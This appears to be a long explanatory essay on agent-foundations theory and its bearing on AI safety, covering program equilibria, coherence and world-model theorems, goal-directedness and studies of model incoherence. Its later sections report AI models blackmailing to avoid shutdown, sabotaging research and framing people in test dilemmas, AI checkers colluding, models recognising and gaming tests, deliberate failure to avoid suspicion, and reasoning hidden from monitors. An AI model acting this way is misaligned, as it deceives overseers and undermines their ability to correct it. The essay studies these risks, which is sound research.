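Letting agents read each other's code adds cooperative equilibria but doesn't remove the bad ones. Two programs that always defect are still in equilibrium, because neither player gains by changing only their own program.

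Duclaux and colleagues listed all the equilibria among eight programs. Mutual cooperation paid each player 2 and mutual defection paid 0. When only one player defected, the defector got 3 and the other got −1. The equilibria fell into three groups. In the first, the players always cooperate and get 2 each. In the second, they always defect and get 0. In the third, they choose among programs at random, both cooperate 11 times in 18, and get 1.5 each on average. In every fully cooperative equilibrium, both players used DUPOC at least one time in nine.

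They then simulated populations in which the more successful programs became more common. Every population that started from a random mixture of the eight programs ended in full cooperation. When they added two more programs, 97.5% of populations did. This is some reason for optimism, though the simulations covered only a few hand-picked programs and a game where the best outcome for both players is obvious.

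Other outcomes are less fair. With the earlier payoffs of 2, 1, 3 and 0, suppose Ann's program cooperates with probability 0.6 if Bob's program always cooperates with it, and otherwise defects. Bob's program cooperates only with this program and otherwise defects. Ann gets 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 3 = 2.4 on average, and Bob gets 0.6 × 2 = 1.2. If Ann switched to another program, Bob's would defect and she would get at most 1. Bob would still get 1.2 from any other program that always cooperates with Ann's, and at most 1 from any that does not. Neither can gain by switching, so this is a program equilibrium too. It depends on Ann's threat to defect, and if Bob writes his program after seeing Ann's, he does best to give in. If both players submit programs that make Ann's demand, both programs defect and each player gets 1. The definition of program equilibrium does not determine who should give way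 or how a program should treat threats.

### Partial access to code

Proofs can establish how small programs will behave, but nobody can yet derive a neural network's behaviour from its weights in this way. Some researchers have therefore used language models to read code instead. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025), language-model agents submitted programs that received each other's code, and some of these programs parsed the opponent's code and adapted their strategy to it. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) replaces formal proof with a more practical method, using language models as approximate interpreters of an opponent's program. Such methods lack the guarantee that protects DUPOC, because a language model can misread code and an opponent could write a program that merely looks cooperative.

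An agent may also have incomplete access to another system. It might be able to question the system without seeing its weights, or know only that both run on the same model. Duclaux and colleagues represent this by giving each program a set of probabilities for which program it faces. They proved that if both players can always swap their program for one that looks the same to the opponent but acts differently, the equilibria without randomisation have the same outcomes as in the ordinary game. In the prisoner's dilemma, that means mutual defection. Partial access can help only if it reveals something about how the other program will behave.

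The experiments varied how cautious the programs were and how much of the uncertainty about an opponent's identity their information removed. A program with a caution of 0.8 cooperated only if it was at least 80% sure that its opponent was one it would cooperate with if it knew the opponent's identity. When the information came from comparing the programs' behaviour, removing 47% of the uncertainty left mutual defection as the only equilibrium outcome. At 48%, full cooperation became possible and every simulated population reached it. Programs with a caution of 0.5 needed only 14%, while those that required certainty needed complete information. These thresholds are specific to the eight programs tested and depend on the convention used for undecided matches.

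More cooperation is not always desirable. Some safety methods have one AI system check another, and if the two cooperated, they would cover for each other. Duclaux and colleagues therefore suggest limiting what such systems can learn about one another. They also point out that a program able to recognise a test can cooperate during the test and defect in a real encounter.

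## What must be true inside a system that acts capably?

The agents in the previous sections have priors, utility functions and decision rules by definition, but nobody specifies these for a neural network. Training adjusts the network's weights until it does well on its tasks, and theories of ideal agents apply to the trained network only if doing well requires something like beliefs, preferences or goals. John Wentworth, a researcher in agent foundations, uses the term "selection theorems" for proofs about what training or evolution has to select for. So far, researchers have proved much more about the knowledge a capable system must have than about its preferences or goals.

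### Does competence require consistent preferences?

Suppose someone prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and will pay $1 to swap what they have for something they prefer. They start with A and pay to swap it for C, then C for B, then B for A. They have A again but are $3 poorer, and each further round costs another $3. The philosopher Johan Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* uses such cases to argue for requirements of rationality. In each case, an otherwise rational agent that violates the requirement ends up paying for something it could have kept for free, even though it knew in advance which choices it would face.

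Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem about preferences between lotteries has four axioms. Completeness and transitivity are familiar from Thornley's work on shutdown: completeness rules out preferential gaps, and transitivity rules out circles like this one. The theorem also requires:

- *Continuity.* If the agent prefers A to B and B to C, then some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.
- *Independence.* If it prefers A to B, it also prefers a chance p of A to the same chance of B, when the rest of the lottery is the same.

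An agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function u such that the agent likes A at least as much as B exactly when E[u(A)] ≥ E[u(B)].

Writers on AI safety have often argued that capable agents will maximise expected utility. They reason that a capable agent does not throw away things it values, and that any agent that fails to maximise expected utility can be led to throw such things away. *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* describes the "coherence theorems" supporting this argument as a very large family.

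A coherence theorem would state that an agent is liable to follow a dominated strategy if it cannot be represented as maximising expected utility. A strategy is dominated if some alternative is better in at least one respect the agent cares about and worse in none. Thornley argued in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023) that no such theorem exists. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem does not qualify, because it assumes the axioms and implies nothing about what happens to an agent that violates them.

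Completeness is the weak point, because people can avoid losing money even if their preferences stay incomplete. The person described earlier has no preference between a week in the mountains and a week by the sea, whether or not the seaside hotel takes £5 off. If they have booked the discounted seaside week, they might swap it for the mountains, then swap the mountains for the seaside at full price, and end up £5 worse off. They can avoid this by never choosing anything worse than an option they have already turned down. Having given up the discounted week, they would then refuse the full-price one.

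Some readers replied that the theorems Thornley discusses are real and clearly have something to do with coherence. That dispute is partly about a name. The dispute over completeness matters more because, as *On Money-Pump Arguments* points out, Gustafsson's pumps for other axioms assume complete preferences. The same page mentions Scott Garrabrant's counterexample to independence, a rational preference that violates the axiom but cannot be pumped. A familiar case is a parent with one sweet and two children, who would rather toss a coin than give the sweet to either child outright. A parent who forgot the toss as soon as the coin landed would want to toss again, and might pay to do so forever, but a parent who remembers it hands over the sweet.

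A capable agent can follow the rule against choosing worse options without gradually completing its preferences, but it must remember what it has turned down. After swapping the discounted seaside week for the mountains, the person refuses the full-price week, as they would if they preferred the mountains to it. However, they can still swap back to the discounted week, so the original gap in their preferences remains. This removes one objection to the shutdown designs that depend on incomplete preferences, though it does not show that training will produce such preferences or preserve them.

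A different defence, from *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, is that people could not detect any circular preferences in a machine much cleverer than they are, so they may as well treat its preferences as coherent. This is reasonable for mistakes too subtle to spot, but an agent with incomplete preferences need not be making any mistake. Treating its preferences as complete would lead people to expect it to resist shutdown when it has no reason to.

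Even a proof that capable agents maximise expected utility would reveal little unless it limited what the utility could depend on. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that any behaviour fits some goal, and the person who keeps paying $3 to swap may just enjoy swapping. The money pump does show that an agent that cares about a resource, and meets people keen to take it, will do better without circular preferences over ordinary outcomes. But this is far from showing that the agent must have a single fixed goal.

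### Does competence require a model of the world?

*An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that people use "world model" for many things, including video generators and learned simulators. In the theorems below, the term means an estimate of the probability P(s′ | s, a) that action a in state s leads to state s′.

The Good Regulator theorem, which Roger Conant and Ross Ashby published in 1970, was an early attempt to show that control requires a model. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) explain in *General agents contain world models* that it proves something much weaker than its usual interpretation, which is that anything that controls a system well must contain a model of it. The theorem shows that, under several strong assumptions, a controller that makes its environment as predictable as possible must respond to each state in one definite way. Conant and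 Ashby count this set of responses as the model, even if the response is the same in every state. For example, if a tank stays full as long as its drain is shut, a lump of concrete in the drain is a good regulator and, by this definition, models the tank.

The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that intelligent behaviour needs no internal model, because the world is its own best model. Richens and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, proved that this cannot be right for an agent that succeeds at a wide enough range of long tasks. They assume that:

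- the environment has finitely many states, and its rules do not change;
- the agent sees the current state exactly, has at least two actions, and can get from any state to any other;
- the agent can take any goal from a certain family as an instruction, and chooses its actions without randomness;
- for every goal with up to n sub-goals, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible.

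The family includes goals that the agent can meet in either of two ways. A repair robot, for instance, might have to fix a machine or else find an engineer. Which way the agent chooses reveals which it can expect to work, and Richens and colleagues use this to extract a world model from its choices alone:

1. Pick a state, an action and a possible result, such as standing at a door, turning the key and the door opening.
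2. Give the agent the goal of trying the key n times and seeing the door open either at most r times or more than r times. Its first move commits it to one of the two.
3. Raise r from 0 to n, and note where the agent switches from "more than r" to "at most r".
4. Divide that value of r by n to estimate the probability that the key works.

Suppose the key has a 30% chance of working on each attempt and n is 10. The door has a 62% chance of opening more than twice, so when r is 2 an ideal agent chooses "more than r". It has a 65% chance of opening at most three times, so when r is 3 the agent switches to "at most r". An observer who sees the switch there can conclude that the key's chance of working is between about 26% and 36%. With a hundred attempts, a switch at 30 narrows the range to between about 29.6% and 30.6%.

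Real agents make mistakes, which blur the switching point. If P is the true probability, the theorem limits the error of the estimate to

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

An agent with half the best possible chance of success has δ = 0.5. For the key, the limit is then 0.09 when n is 101, and 0.009 when n is 10,001. Even an agent that often fails at very long tasks must therefore contain an accurate model if it succeeds reasonably often compared with the best possible agent. Rare events are an exception, and they include some of the disasters people would most like an agent to know about. For a result with probability 0.001, the limit at n = 101 is 0.006, so the agent need not know whether the result happens once in a thousand tries or never.

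Richens and colleagues tested the method on a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. They trained agents on records of random behaviour, using longer records to produce more capable agents. Every agent failed some goals completely, which violated the theorem's last assumption. The extracted models were still accurate on average, and their error shrank roughly in proportion to 1/√n, where n was the greatest depth at which the agent's average regret stayed at or below 0.04.

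The result does not show how the agent stores or uses the model. An enormous table listing the right action for every goal and every history would pass the test, because the method derives the probabilities from the agent's choices. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that they have shown only that the policy contains the information, not that the agent plans with it. No real network is big enough to hold such a table, so a real network must compress the information, and researchers have found some of these compressed representations. For example, Richens and colleagues cite a network trained on a board game that represented the positions on the board.

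### What if the agent sees only part of the world?

Most real agents have incomplete information and do well on average rather than on every task. Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, extended the theory to such agents, including those that choose at random. He turns prediction into betting. The agent bets on whether some result will follow a given series of actions. If the result has a probability that is m above or below one half, and the agent makes the worse bet with probability w, its regret as a share of the best possible success rate is

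w × 4m / (1 + 2m)

Low regret therefore leaves little room for bad bets, except where the odds are nearly even.

Suppose a robot must bet on whether a push will open a closed door. In one history, it saw someone lock the door, and a push will open it with probability 0.1. In another, it saw someone unlock the door, and the probability is 0.9. The door looks the same either way. A robot that remembers what it saw can bet on the likelier outcome and win 90% of the time. A robot with the same memory state after both histories must bet on "open" with the same probability q in each. It wins with probability 0.9 − 0.8q in the first and 0.1 + 0.8q in the second, which averages 0.5 whatever q is. Its average regret is 1 − 0.5/0.9, or about 0.44.

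The robot therefore needs memory to act competently. If every test were like this one, a robot with an average regret of 0.02 could confuse at most about 4.5% of the pairs of histories (0.02/0.44 ≈ 0.045).

Simple bets reveal only which outcome an agent thinks is more likely. An agent that thinks the door will open with probability 0.6 bets the same way as one that thinks 0.9. Nayebi proved that even perfect betting can fail to reveal the probabilities, but that asking the agent to choose between betting on the door and entering a lottery with known odds, which vary from question to question, does reveal them. With K different lotteries and an average regret of δ, the mean squared error of the resulting estimates is at most 2δ + 1/(4K²). For ten lotteries and a regret of 0.01, the bound is 0.0225, which means a typical error of up to 0.15. That is still rather coarse.

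Relaxing the assumptions also weakens the result in the fully observed case. In the theorem by Richens and colleagues, the error approaches zero as goals get longer, even if the agent often fails. Nayebi's bound on the error has an extra term proportional to the average regret, which remains however long the goals are. This makes sense, because an agent can do well on average and still do very badly on the few tasks that involve a particular door. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) independently extended the original theorem to similar settings and to agents that succeed at fewer kinds of goal.

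*Towards a Science of Capable Autonomous Agents & Provable Safety* (Nayebi, 2026) also considers agents that face a mixture of conditions. In one example, an animal should change both where it forages and which way it goes home while a predator is nearby. To keep doing this once the predator is out of sight, it needs a lasting internal record of the danger. Nayebi compares such records to basic components of emotion. The theorem supports the need for a record, but the comparison with emotion is only an analogy based on what the record does.

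### What the theorems leave out

Neither set of results covers goals that a single action settles. Richens and colleagues proved that an agent can achieve all such goals perfectly while its choices put no useful limits on the probabilities. Nayebi gives the example of a thermostat, which controls a room's temperature without predicting anything, by switching the heating on below a set temperature and off above it. So success at many short tasks is much weaker evidence of a world model than success at a few kinds of long ones.

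The models also contain limited information about causes. They cover what will happen if the agent acts, but not what would have happened if it had acted differently in the same case. Suppose each of two drugs cures half of all patients. They might cure the same half, or each might cure exactly the patients the other fails to cure. An agent could prescribe well in either case, so its success would not show whether a patient who died on one drug would have lived on the other. Richens and colleagues point out that when two features always change together, an agent doesn't need to know which causes the other unless it must also cope with changes in the environment itself.

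The proofs assume that the agent has been given a goal and infer what it must know to achieve it. They don't show what the agent would pursue if nobody gave it a goal. An accurate model is equally useful to an agent whether its intentions are good or harmful.

### Would two capable systems share concepts?

Nayebi's theory implies that if two agents have almost no regret on the same tasks, and neither remembers more than those tasks require, their memories must be the same up to relabelling. This is encouraging for anyone who hopes to translate a machine's concepts into human ones, but real systems remember a great deal that no particular test requires.

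Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, ask when translation is guaranteed. Suppose Ann and Bob make the same predictions about two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂. Each explains the connection between the parts with some hidden quantity, or latent, and the two latents may be completely different. Ann's latent is *natural* if it meets two conditions:

- *Mediation.* Once the latent is known, X₁ and X₂ carry no further information about each other.
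- *Redundancy.* Anyone could work out the latent from X₁ alone, or from X₂ alone.

The temperature of a gas in a sealed box is approximately natural. A small region anywhere in the box is enough to measure it, and once the temperature is known, the exact motions of the molecules in one region reveal almost nothing about the motions in a distant region.

Wentworth and Lorell proved that if Ann's latent is natural, it is a function of any latent Bob uses that also satisfies mediation. This is because Bob's latent accounts for everything the two parts have in common, and Ann's latent is something they have in common. Conversely, only natural latents come with this guarantee. Bob could use X₁ itself as his latent, since X₁ trivially accounts for whatever it shares with X₂. Ann's latent is then a function of Bob's only if X₁ is enough to determine it, and the same argument applies to X₂.

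Exact natural latents are rare, but the theorem allows for error. If Bob's latent satisfies mediation to within ε₁ bits, and each part determines Ann's to within ε₂ bits, then Bob's latent leaves at most ε₁ + 2ε₂ bits of uncertainty about Ann's. (A fair coin toss has one bit of uncertainty.) In Wentworth and Lorell's example, someone tosses a coin in two batches of 1,000, with every possible bias equally likely beforehand. Bob's latent is the bias, which satisfies mediation exactly. Ann's is whichever side came up more often in the first batch. The second batch leaves only 0.058 bits of uncertainty about Ann's latent, nearly all of it from coins that are close to fair. By the theorem, the bias therefore leaves at most about 0.12 bits.

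The theorem requires Ann and Bob to make the same predictions and to divide the world into the same parts. A machine that predicts much better than people would meet the first requirement only where people already predict well. Even when both requirements are met, the theorem shows that a translation exists but does not provide it. Temperature is an easy case because every part of the gas carries the same information about it. Nobody has shown that what a person wants is a natural latent, and someone's choices at work may suggest quite different wants from their choices at home.

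### What makes something an agent?

None of these results shows whether a system has a goal at all. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposed a causal definition of an agent as, roughly, a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently. Suppose somebody rewires a house so that the heating switch turns on the air conditioning. A thermostat would keep turning the switch on as the room got colder, so it is not an agent by this test, whereas a person would soon start using the switch differently. The answer can depend on what we count as the system. A trained network whose weights no longer change may also carry on as before, although the training process that produced it would have produced a different network in the rewired house.

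*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) treats goal-directedness as a matter of degree. For a given utility function, it considers policies that reach some level of expected utility and are otherwise as random as possible. In a single choice, such a policy picks each action with probability proportional to exp(β × utility), so a larger β shifts probability toward actions with higher utility. The paper measures goal-directedness by how well the best-fitting policy of this kind predicts what the system does.

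Suppose a system chooses between actions worth 1 and 0, and picks the better one 90% of the time. The best fit has a β of about 2.2, and it predicts each choice 0.53 bits better than random guessing. A system that chose at random would score 0, and one that always picked the better action would score 1. A utility function that values everything equally also scores 0, because it predicts random behaviour. But the measure still depends on which utility functions one allows, since a complicated enough function can fit any fixed habit.

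A group may also have goals that none of its members has. Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026) study this possibility in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* because several simple AI systems might together form such a group. They define an agent as something that responds rationally to a utility function in every context. Anything meets this definition if the utility function is constant, so they call an agent non-trivial only if its policy differs between at least two contexts.

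Jørgensen and colleagues' main example is a common type of reinforcement learner with two parts. The actor chooses whatever action the critic rates highest, while the critic's only objective is to rate actions accurately. Suppose the critic rates left at 5 and right at 3, but the true rewards are 2 and 3. The actor goes left, the critic lowers its rating to 2, and the actor then goes right. The reward has risen from 2 to 3, although neither part had that as its objective. They justify treating the pair as one agent that maximises reward by showing that this simpler description faithfully summarises the detailed causal model.

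### How consistent are the errors of real models?

Current systems are not the tidy agents of von Neumann and Morgenstern. Richens and colleagues cite research showing that they violate the axioms of rational choice, which is why their own theorem assumes only competence. A more direct test of the picture comes from Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, who asked whether models fail by consistently doing the wrong thing or by behaving erratically. They ran models on each question at least 30 times and divided the error into two parts:

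error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the correct one, and variance is how much its answers differ from one run to the next. "Error-incoherence" is variance divided by total error, which is squared bias plus variance. If a model's code passes a test in 27 of 30 runs, its average result is 0.9, its squared bias is 0.01 and its variance is 0.09, so its error-incoherence is 0.9. If it passes in only 3 runs, the squared bias is 0.81, the variance is still 0.09 and the error-incoherence is 0.1. For a single pass-or-fail test, error-incoherence equals the pass rate. A high value means that another attempt would probably fix most of the errors.

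The study covered Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family. The tasks included difficult science questions, 5,700 general-knowledge questions, 500 programming problems and questions about safety, such as whether the model would mind being disconnected. In every setting, error-incoherence was higher when the models reasoned longer or took more actions. Harder questions take longer, so Hägele and colleagues also compared long and short attempts at the same question. The long attempts were about as accurate as the short ones but much less consistent.

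*another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper* suggests that the correlation between longer reasoning and more varied answers may be due to the questions rather than the models. On many questions, a short argument can plausibly support only one or two answers, while a long one can support several, so anyone who reasoned at length would give more varied answers. The correlation is not in dispute, and it matters in practice whatever its cause.

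Model size had a less regular effect. As Qwen3 models grew to 32 billion parameters, they became more accurate on all questions and more consistent on easy ones. They tended to become less consistent on the hardest questions, though this trend was noisy. Hägele and colleagues also trained small networks, of 47,000 to 5 million parameters, to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. As these networks got larger, their bias fell faster than their variance, as if they learned which point to aim for before they learned to reach it reliably.

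Averaging o4-mini's answers to the science questions reduced variance in proportion to the number of answers averaged, up to 32, and left bias unchanged. An agent cannot average over 32 attempts once it has deleted a file or sent an email, so averaging helps less when a system acts than when it gives advice.

Hägele and colleagues concluded that failures of advanced AI are more likely to resemble industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* objects that their measure of incoherence cannot support this conclusion. By that measure, a model that rarely erred would still count as highly incoherent if nearly all its errors were random, while a rock would count as perfectly coherent. In the Gemma 3 family, incoherence fell with model size on four of five groups of questions and rose slightly only on the hardest. The small networks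 were also biased because they lacked ability, not because they were aiming at something else. One of the study's authors replied that "coherence" had been a confusing word for what they measured and that some of the writing had overstated the implications, especially for superintelligence. The study now uses the narrower term "error-incoherence".

The objection is right about goals. Hägele and colleagues did the research in summer 2025, and newer models have since overtaken those they tested. Testing newer models would not fix the main difficulty, which is that their measure compares answers with the correct answer, not with whatever the model might be trying to achieve. A model whose goal was to fail a test, and which picked a different wrong answer each time to avoid suspicion, would look like a "hot mess". To find out whether it had a goal, someone would have to change what its answers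 led to, as in the test Kenton and colleagues proposed, and see whether the answers changed too.

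## Does this theory help to make real systems safe?

Little of the theory in the earlier sections has gone into AI systems that people use. Developers make their models safer by training them on examples of good behaviour, testing them and fixing the faults they find. Researchers disagree about whether this will still work for much more capable systems, and about whether foundational theory could offer anything better in time.

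### The case for theory

In 2026 Shafi Goldwasser, Vinod Vaikuntanathan and Adam Tauman Kalai founded the Institute for Responsible Superintelligence (RESI) in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Goldwasser and Vaikuntanathan are cryptographers, and Kalai left OpenAI's safety team to start the institute. Goldwasser won a Turing Award and co-invented zero-knowledge proofs, which convince someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The founders want designers to specify safety properties in advance and achieve them with mechanisms that people can analyse before deployment.

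RESI's main argument is that tests can find failures but cannot rule out a whole class of them. Suppose a model passes all of 10,000 independent tests. Its failure rate is then probably below 3 in 10,000, since a model with that rate would have only a 5% chance of passing them all. Over ten million uses, that still allows about 3,000 failures. Even this limit holds only if the tests are a fair sample of how people will use the model.

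RESI's favourite precedent is cryptography. Early cipher designers patched their ciphers whenever somebody broke them. Modern cryptography began when researchers defined security precisely and then invented methods that met the definition under explicit assumptions. In one such definition, which goes back to work by Goldwasser and Silvio Micali in 1982, an attacker picks two messages and receives an encryption of one of them. The scheme is secure if no efficient attacker can guess which message it was with a probability noticeably above one half. This definition rules out any public-key scheme that always encrypts a message in the same way, because the attacker can encrypt both messages with the public key and compare. Someone who tested the scheme only by trying to decode intercepted messages might never notice the flaw.

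Nobody has defined a safe AI system as exactly as cryptographers define a secure one, and harm is much harder to define than a leaked message. Cryptographers choose every step of their algorithms, whereas the developers of a neural network choose a training procedure and then have to find out what it produced. The precedent from cryptography is therefore more convincing for the parts of a system that people design, such as a protocol for one program to check another's work. Several of the directions RESI is considering involve designed parts like these, including verification, incentives and legal mechanisms.

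Alex Altair, who has worked on agent foundations since 2022, gives another reason in *My research agenda in agent foundations*. In most fields people learn by building prototypes and watching them fail, but with very powerful AI there may be only one chance. Altair uses proofs to understand how systems behave, not to build a provably safe machine. For example, he would like an objective way to tell whether a trained network contains an optimiser, meaning something that steers the world into a small range of states. This could improve safety tests. He also asks whether a powerful optimiser could be inherently limited to one domain, and the answer could help designers. He thinks one more person would generally do more good by helping to slow AI development, but considers theory his own comparative advantage.

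In *Agent foundations: not really math, not really science* (2025), Altair explains why he does no experiments. He argues that people already know the laws behind AI, namely the mathematics of computation and the learning algorithms, and need to work out what follows from them. A chemist, by contrast, observes something and looks for the laws behind it. The agents Altair wants to understand do not exist yet, and he thinks current models do not show the relevant behaviour. He compares his work to Alan Turing's 1936 theory of computation, which he doubts depended on any experiment.

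### The case against

The longest reply to Altair's post came from a reader who found it hard to believe that experiments could be irrelevant. Researchers can already study two kinds of roughly agent-like system, people and current AI models. If a theory of agents implies nothing about either, the reader saw no reason to expect it to fit the first powerful AI systems, which may be just as untidy. The reader quoted Soares, who co-wrote much of the theory in this field and expects the first minds people build to be a tangle of parts with no clearly separate goal.

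The same reader argued that people remember the elegant mathematics that proved useful and forget the much larger amount that did not. Turing's theory may also be a misleading example, because computation is unusual in having a simple, exact definition. Agency could be more like whatever makes a business succeed, which nobody expects to capture in a few equations. Another reader compared agent foundations to string theory, because both focus on conditions that nobody can test.

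A defender answered that Einstein's relativity, information theory and much else began with thought rather than experiment, and that most experiments lead nowhere too. The critic replied that scientists kept these theories because they later passed tests. Altair's example of the nuclear physicists supports the critic. They got the first reactions mostly right on the first try, but they had spent years measuring how neutrons behave before they built a reactor.

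Some of this research makes testable predictions, despite the charge that none of it does. Richens and colleagues checked their theorem about world models on trained agents, and Cullen and colleagues tested language models for neutrality about shutdown. One participant in the discussion of Altair's post predicted that language models would do reasonably well at Solomonoff's prediction problem without special training, and an experiment supported this. But the charge is fair for logical induction and reflective oracles, whose main theorems describe what happens eventually, or what happens to agents that no computer could run.

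### Why MIRI left the field

MIRI produced much of the early theory and later stopped supporting it. According to *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, agent foundations became MIRI's main focus in 2013. From 2017 to 2020 it concentrated on a separate, more engineering-heavy programme, which Soares said in December 2020 had "largely failed". His assessment did not cover agent foundations, which MIRI continued to support on a smaller scale.

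In January 2024 MIRI announced that policy and communications would probably take priority over research. It thought alignment research very unlikely to succeed in time. In a poll of most of its researchers in late 2023, the median estimate was that artificial general intelligence, roughly AI as capable as people in all areas, was nine years away. One staff member disagreed, arguing that research was still MIRI's comparative advantage and that its experience with agent foundations could help regulators.

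That June, MIRI announced that its Agent Foundations team, which included Garrabrant, would leave to work independently. Soares and Yudkowsky had set the team up, but rapid progress in AI had made them increasingly pessimistic that such work would produce significant results soon enough. MIRI had considered redirecting the team or hosting it as a separate group with its own funding, but decided against both.

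This was mainly a judgement about time, and MIRI never disowned the mathematics. An employee, speaking personally in a discussion of *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser*, called the team "a slam dunk at the time". The judgement still counts against foundational work, because Soares and Yudkowsky had produced several of the results themselves and had good reason to hope they would be useful. But someone who expects powerful AI to take several decades could accept everything they said about the difficulty of the work and still continue it.

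MIRI's decision is also hard to reconcile with its policy goals. One reader of *MIRI's June 2024 Newsletter* (2024) pointed out that a halt to AI development is valuable because it gives people time to do something, and asked why MIRI would not support research on the problems it thinks need solving. A MIRI employee answered that MIRI's leaders did not have enough hope in agent foundations in particular, although the employee was glad the field existed.

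### Is unfinished theory worth having?

Vladimir Nesov (2025), in *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research*, argued that a lack of time is not a decisive objection to long-term research, because AI systems may soon be able to continue work that people cannot finish. People will have to tell these systems what to work on, and they can do that better for a subject they already partly understand. Without a partial theory, they would have to rely more on the AI's own judgement about what matters. Nesov thinks this applies especially to agent foundations and decision theory, since research on monitoring current models can pay off sooner without AI systems continuing it.

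One reader replied that short timelines probably still make such research about ten times less useful, because it takes time away from work on existing systems or on policy. The reader added that a flawed theory could send later AI researchers in the wrong direction, and that theorists have an obvious motive to believe Nesov's argument. Even after a tenfold reduction, an hour of theory would be worth more than an hour spent improving monitors if it would otherwise be worth more than ten times as much, but nobody has a good estimate of that ratio.

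Another reader objected that the AIs doing the research might be misaligned. People would then have to check their work, and it is much easier to check a proof than to tell whether its definitions describe the right thing. Nesov's argument is therefore a stronger reason to work out what would count as a good solution than to collect more partial results.

Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) recommends weighing both the probability of each timeline and how much good a plan would do in it. Suppose powerful AI has a 60% chance of arriving soon and a 40% chance of arriving much later, and a theoretical project would do 1 unit of good in the first case and 10 in the second. The expected benefit is 0.6 + 4 = 4.6 units, and 87% of it comes from the less likely case.

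Christiano, who returned to ARC as executive director in 2026, defends its work as a backup plan. In *Returning to ARC* (2026), he estimates a 20–30% chance that existing methods will break down before AI becomes broadly superhuman. By "break down" he means that people could no longer get competitive work out of an AI system without it taking over. Slowing development might then gain months or a few years, but he expects people to spend much of that time dealing with emergencies, so he would rather do some of the thinking beforehand.

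Christiano gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals in time. He expects the next few years of ARC's work to reduce the risk by a couple of percent, for example from 20% to 19.6%. That would follow if success halved the risk and the work made success four percentage points more likely.

These numbers are guesses, but they make Christiano's argument easier to criticise. He thinks it fairly likely that existing methods could work in principle but that developers will fail to apply them well enough. In that case, people who improved how developers use existing methods would do more good than ARC. He also thinks that if ARC's approach is going to fail, ARC has a good chance of finding out within 6 to 12 months, which is unusually fast for foundational research.

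### Are training and testing enough?

In 2025 Anthropic reported that models from several companies sometimes behaved very badly in fictional dilemmas, such as by blackmailing an engineer to avoid shutdown. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026) attributes this behaviour in the Claude 4 models largely to a gap in their safety training. Most of that training consisted of ordinary chats, while in the dilemmas the model used tools and acted on its own.

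They tried several ways to fill the gap in Claude Sonnet 4. The table shows how often, on average, the model misbehaved in three tests that gave it a chance to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. A token is a word or part of a word.

| Added training | Amount of text | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Resisting similar temptations | 30 million tokens | 15% |
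| Resisting them and giving good reasons | about 30 million tokens | 3% |
| The same, with more examples | about 85 million tokens | 1% |
| Advising users on the users' own dilemmas | 3 million tokens | about 1% |

Training on the advice worked as well as training on the largest set of rehearsals and used one twenty-eighth of the text, even though the model never faced a temptation itself during that training. The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. When Kutasov and colleagues skipped the step where Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution (Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave), the rate rose to 19%.

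The model trained on advice also did best in a broader automated audit. Anthropic had trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on imitations of the dilemmas, and it almost never blackmailed anyone. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not had that training. Training on the imitations made the dilemmas a less informative test and did little to improve the model's behaviour elsewhere.

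Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AI systems. This reduced the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%, and such improvements persisted through later reinforcement learning. OpenAI had less success with a similar method, reporting in *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* that the effects of documents about misaligned AI tended to disappear after further training in reasoning. In realistic tests, it made little difference whether the documents described aligned or misaligned AI. The two companies used different models and documents, so their results do not contradict each other, but they show how hard it is to predict which effects will carry over. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape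 Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

Existing theory would have given Anthropic reason to expect the problem, but no way to fix it. Armstrong and Mindermann had proved that many different goals fit the same behaviour, which is a reason to doubt that examples of good behaviour alone will teach a model the right goal. Their theorem gives no reason to think that advising users would work better. Nayebi's guarantee for corrigible agents assumes that the agent's learned safety scores are nearly right in every situation, which is in doubt here. Kutasov and colleagues found their best method by building many datasets and comparing the results. The explanations ARC hopes to find might distinguish a model that has learned a principle from one that has learned to pass a test, but ARC cannot yet produce them even for simple trained networks.

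Models can also recognise tests. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, gives an example in his talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0% for misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's tests, but researchers then realised that the model had become much better at telling when it was being tested. Game theory covers this case, but the danger was clear without a theorem, and no theorem shows how to design a test that a capable model will not recognise.

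Developers therefore also watch models at work, usually by having another model review their actions and written reasoning. In December 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that several properties that make this monitoring possible are weakening. Newer models more often solve hard problems without writing out their reasoning, and when they do write it out, they have more control over what it reveals. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues write in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026) that some of these changes came faster than they had expected.

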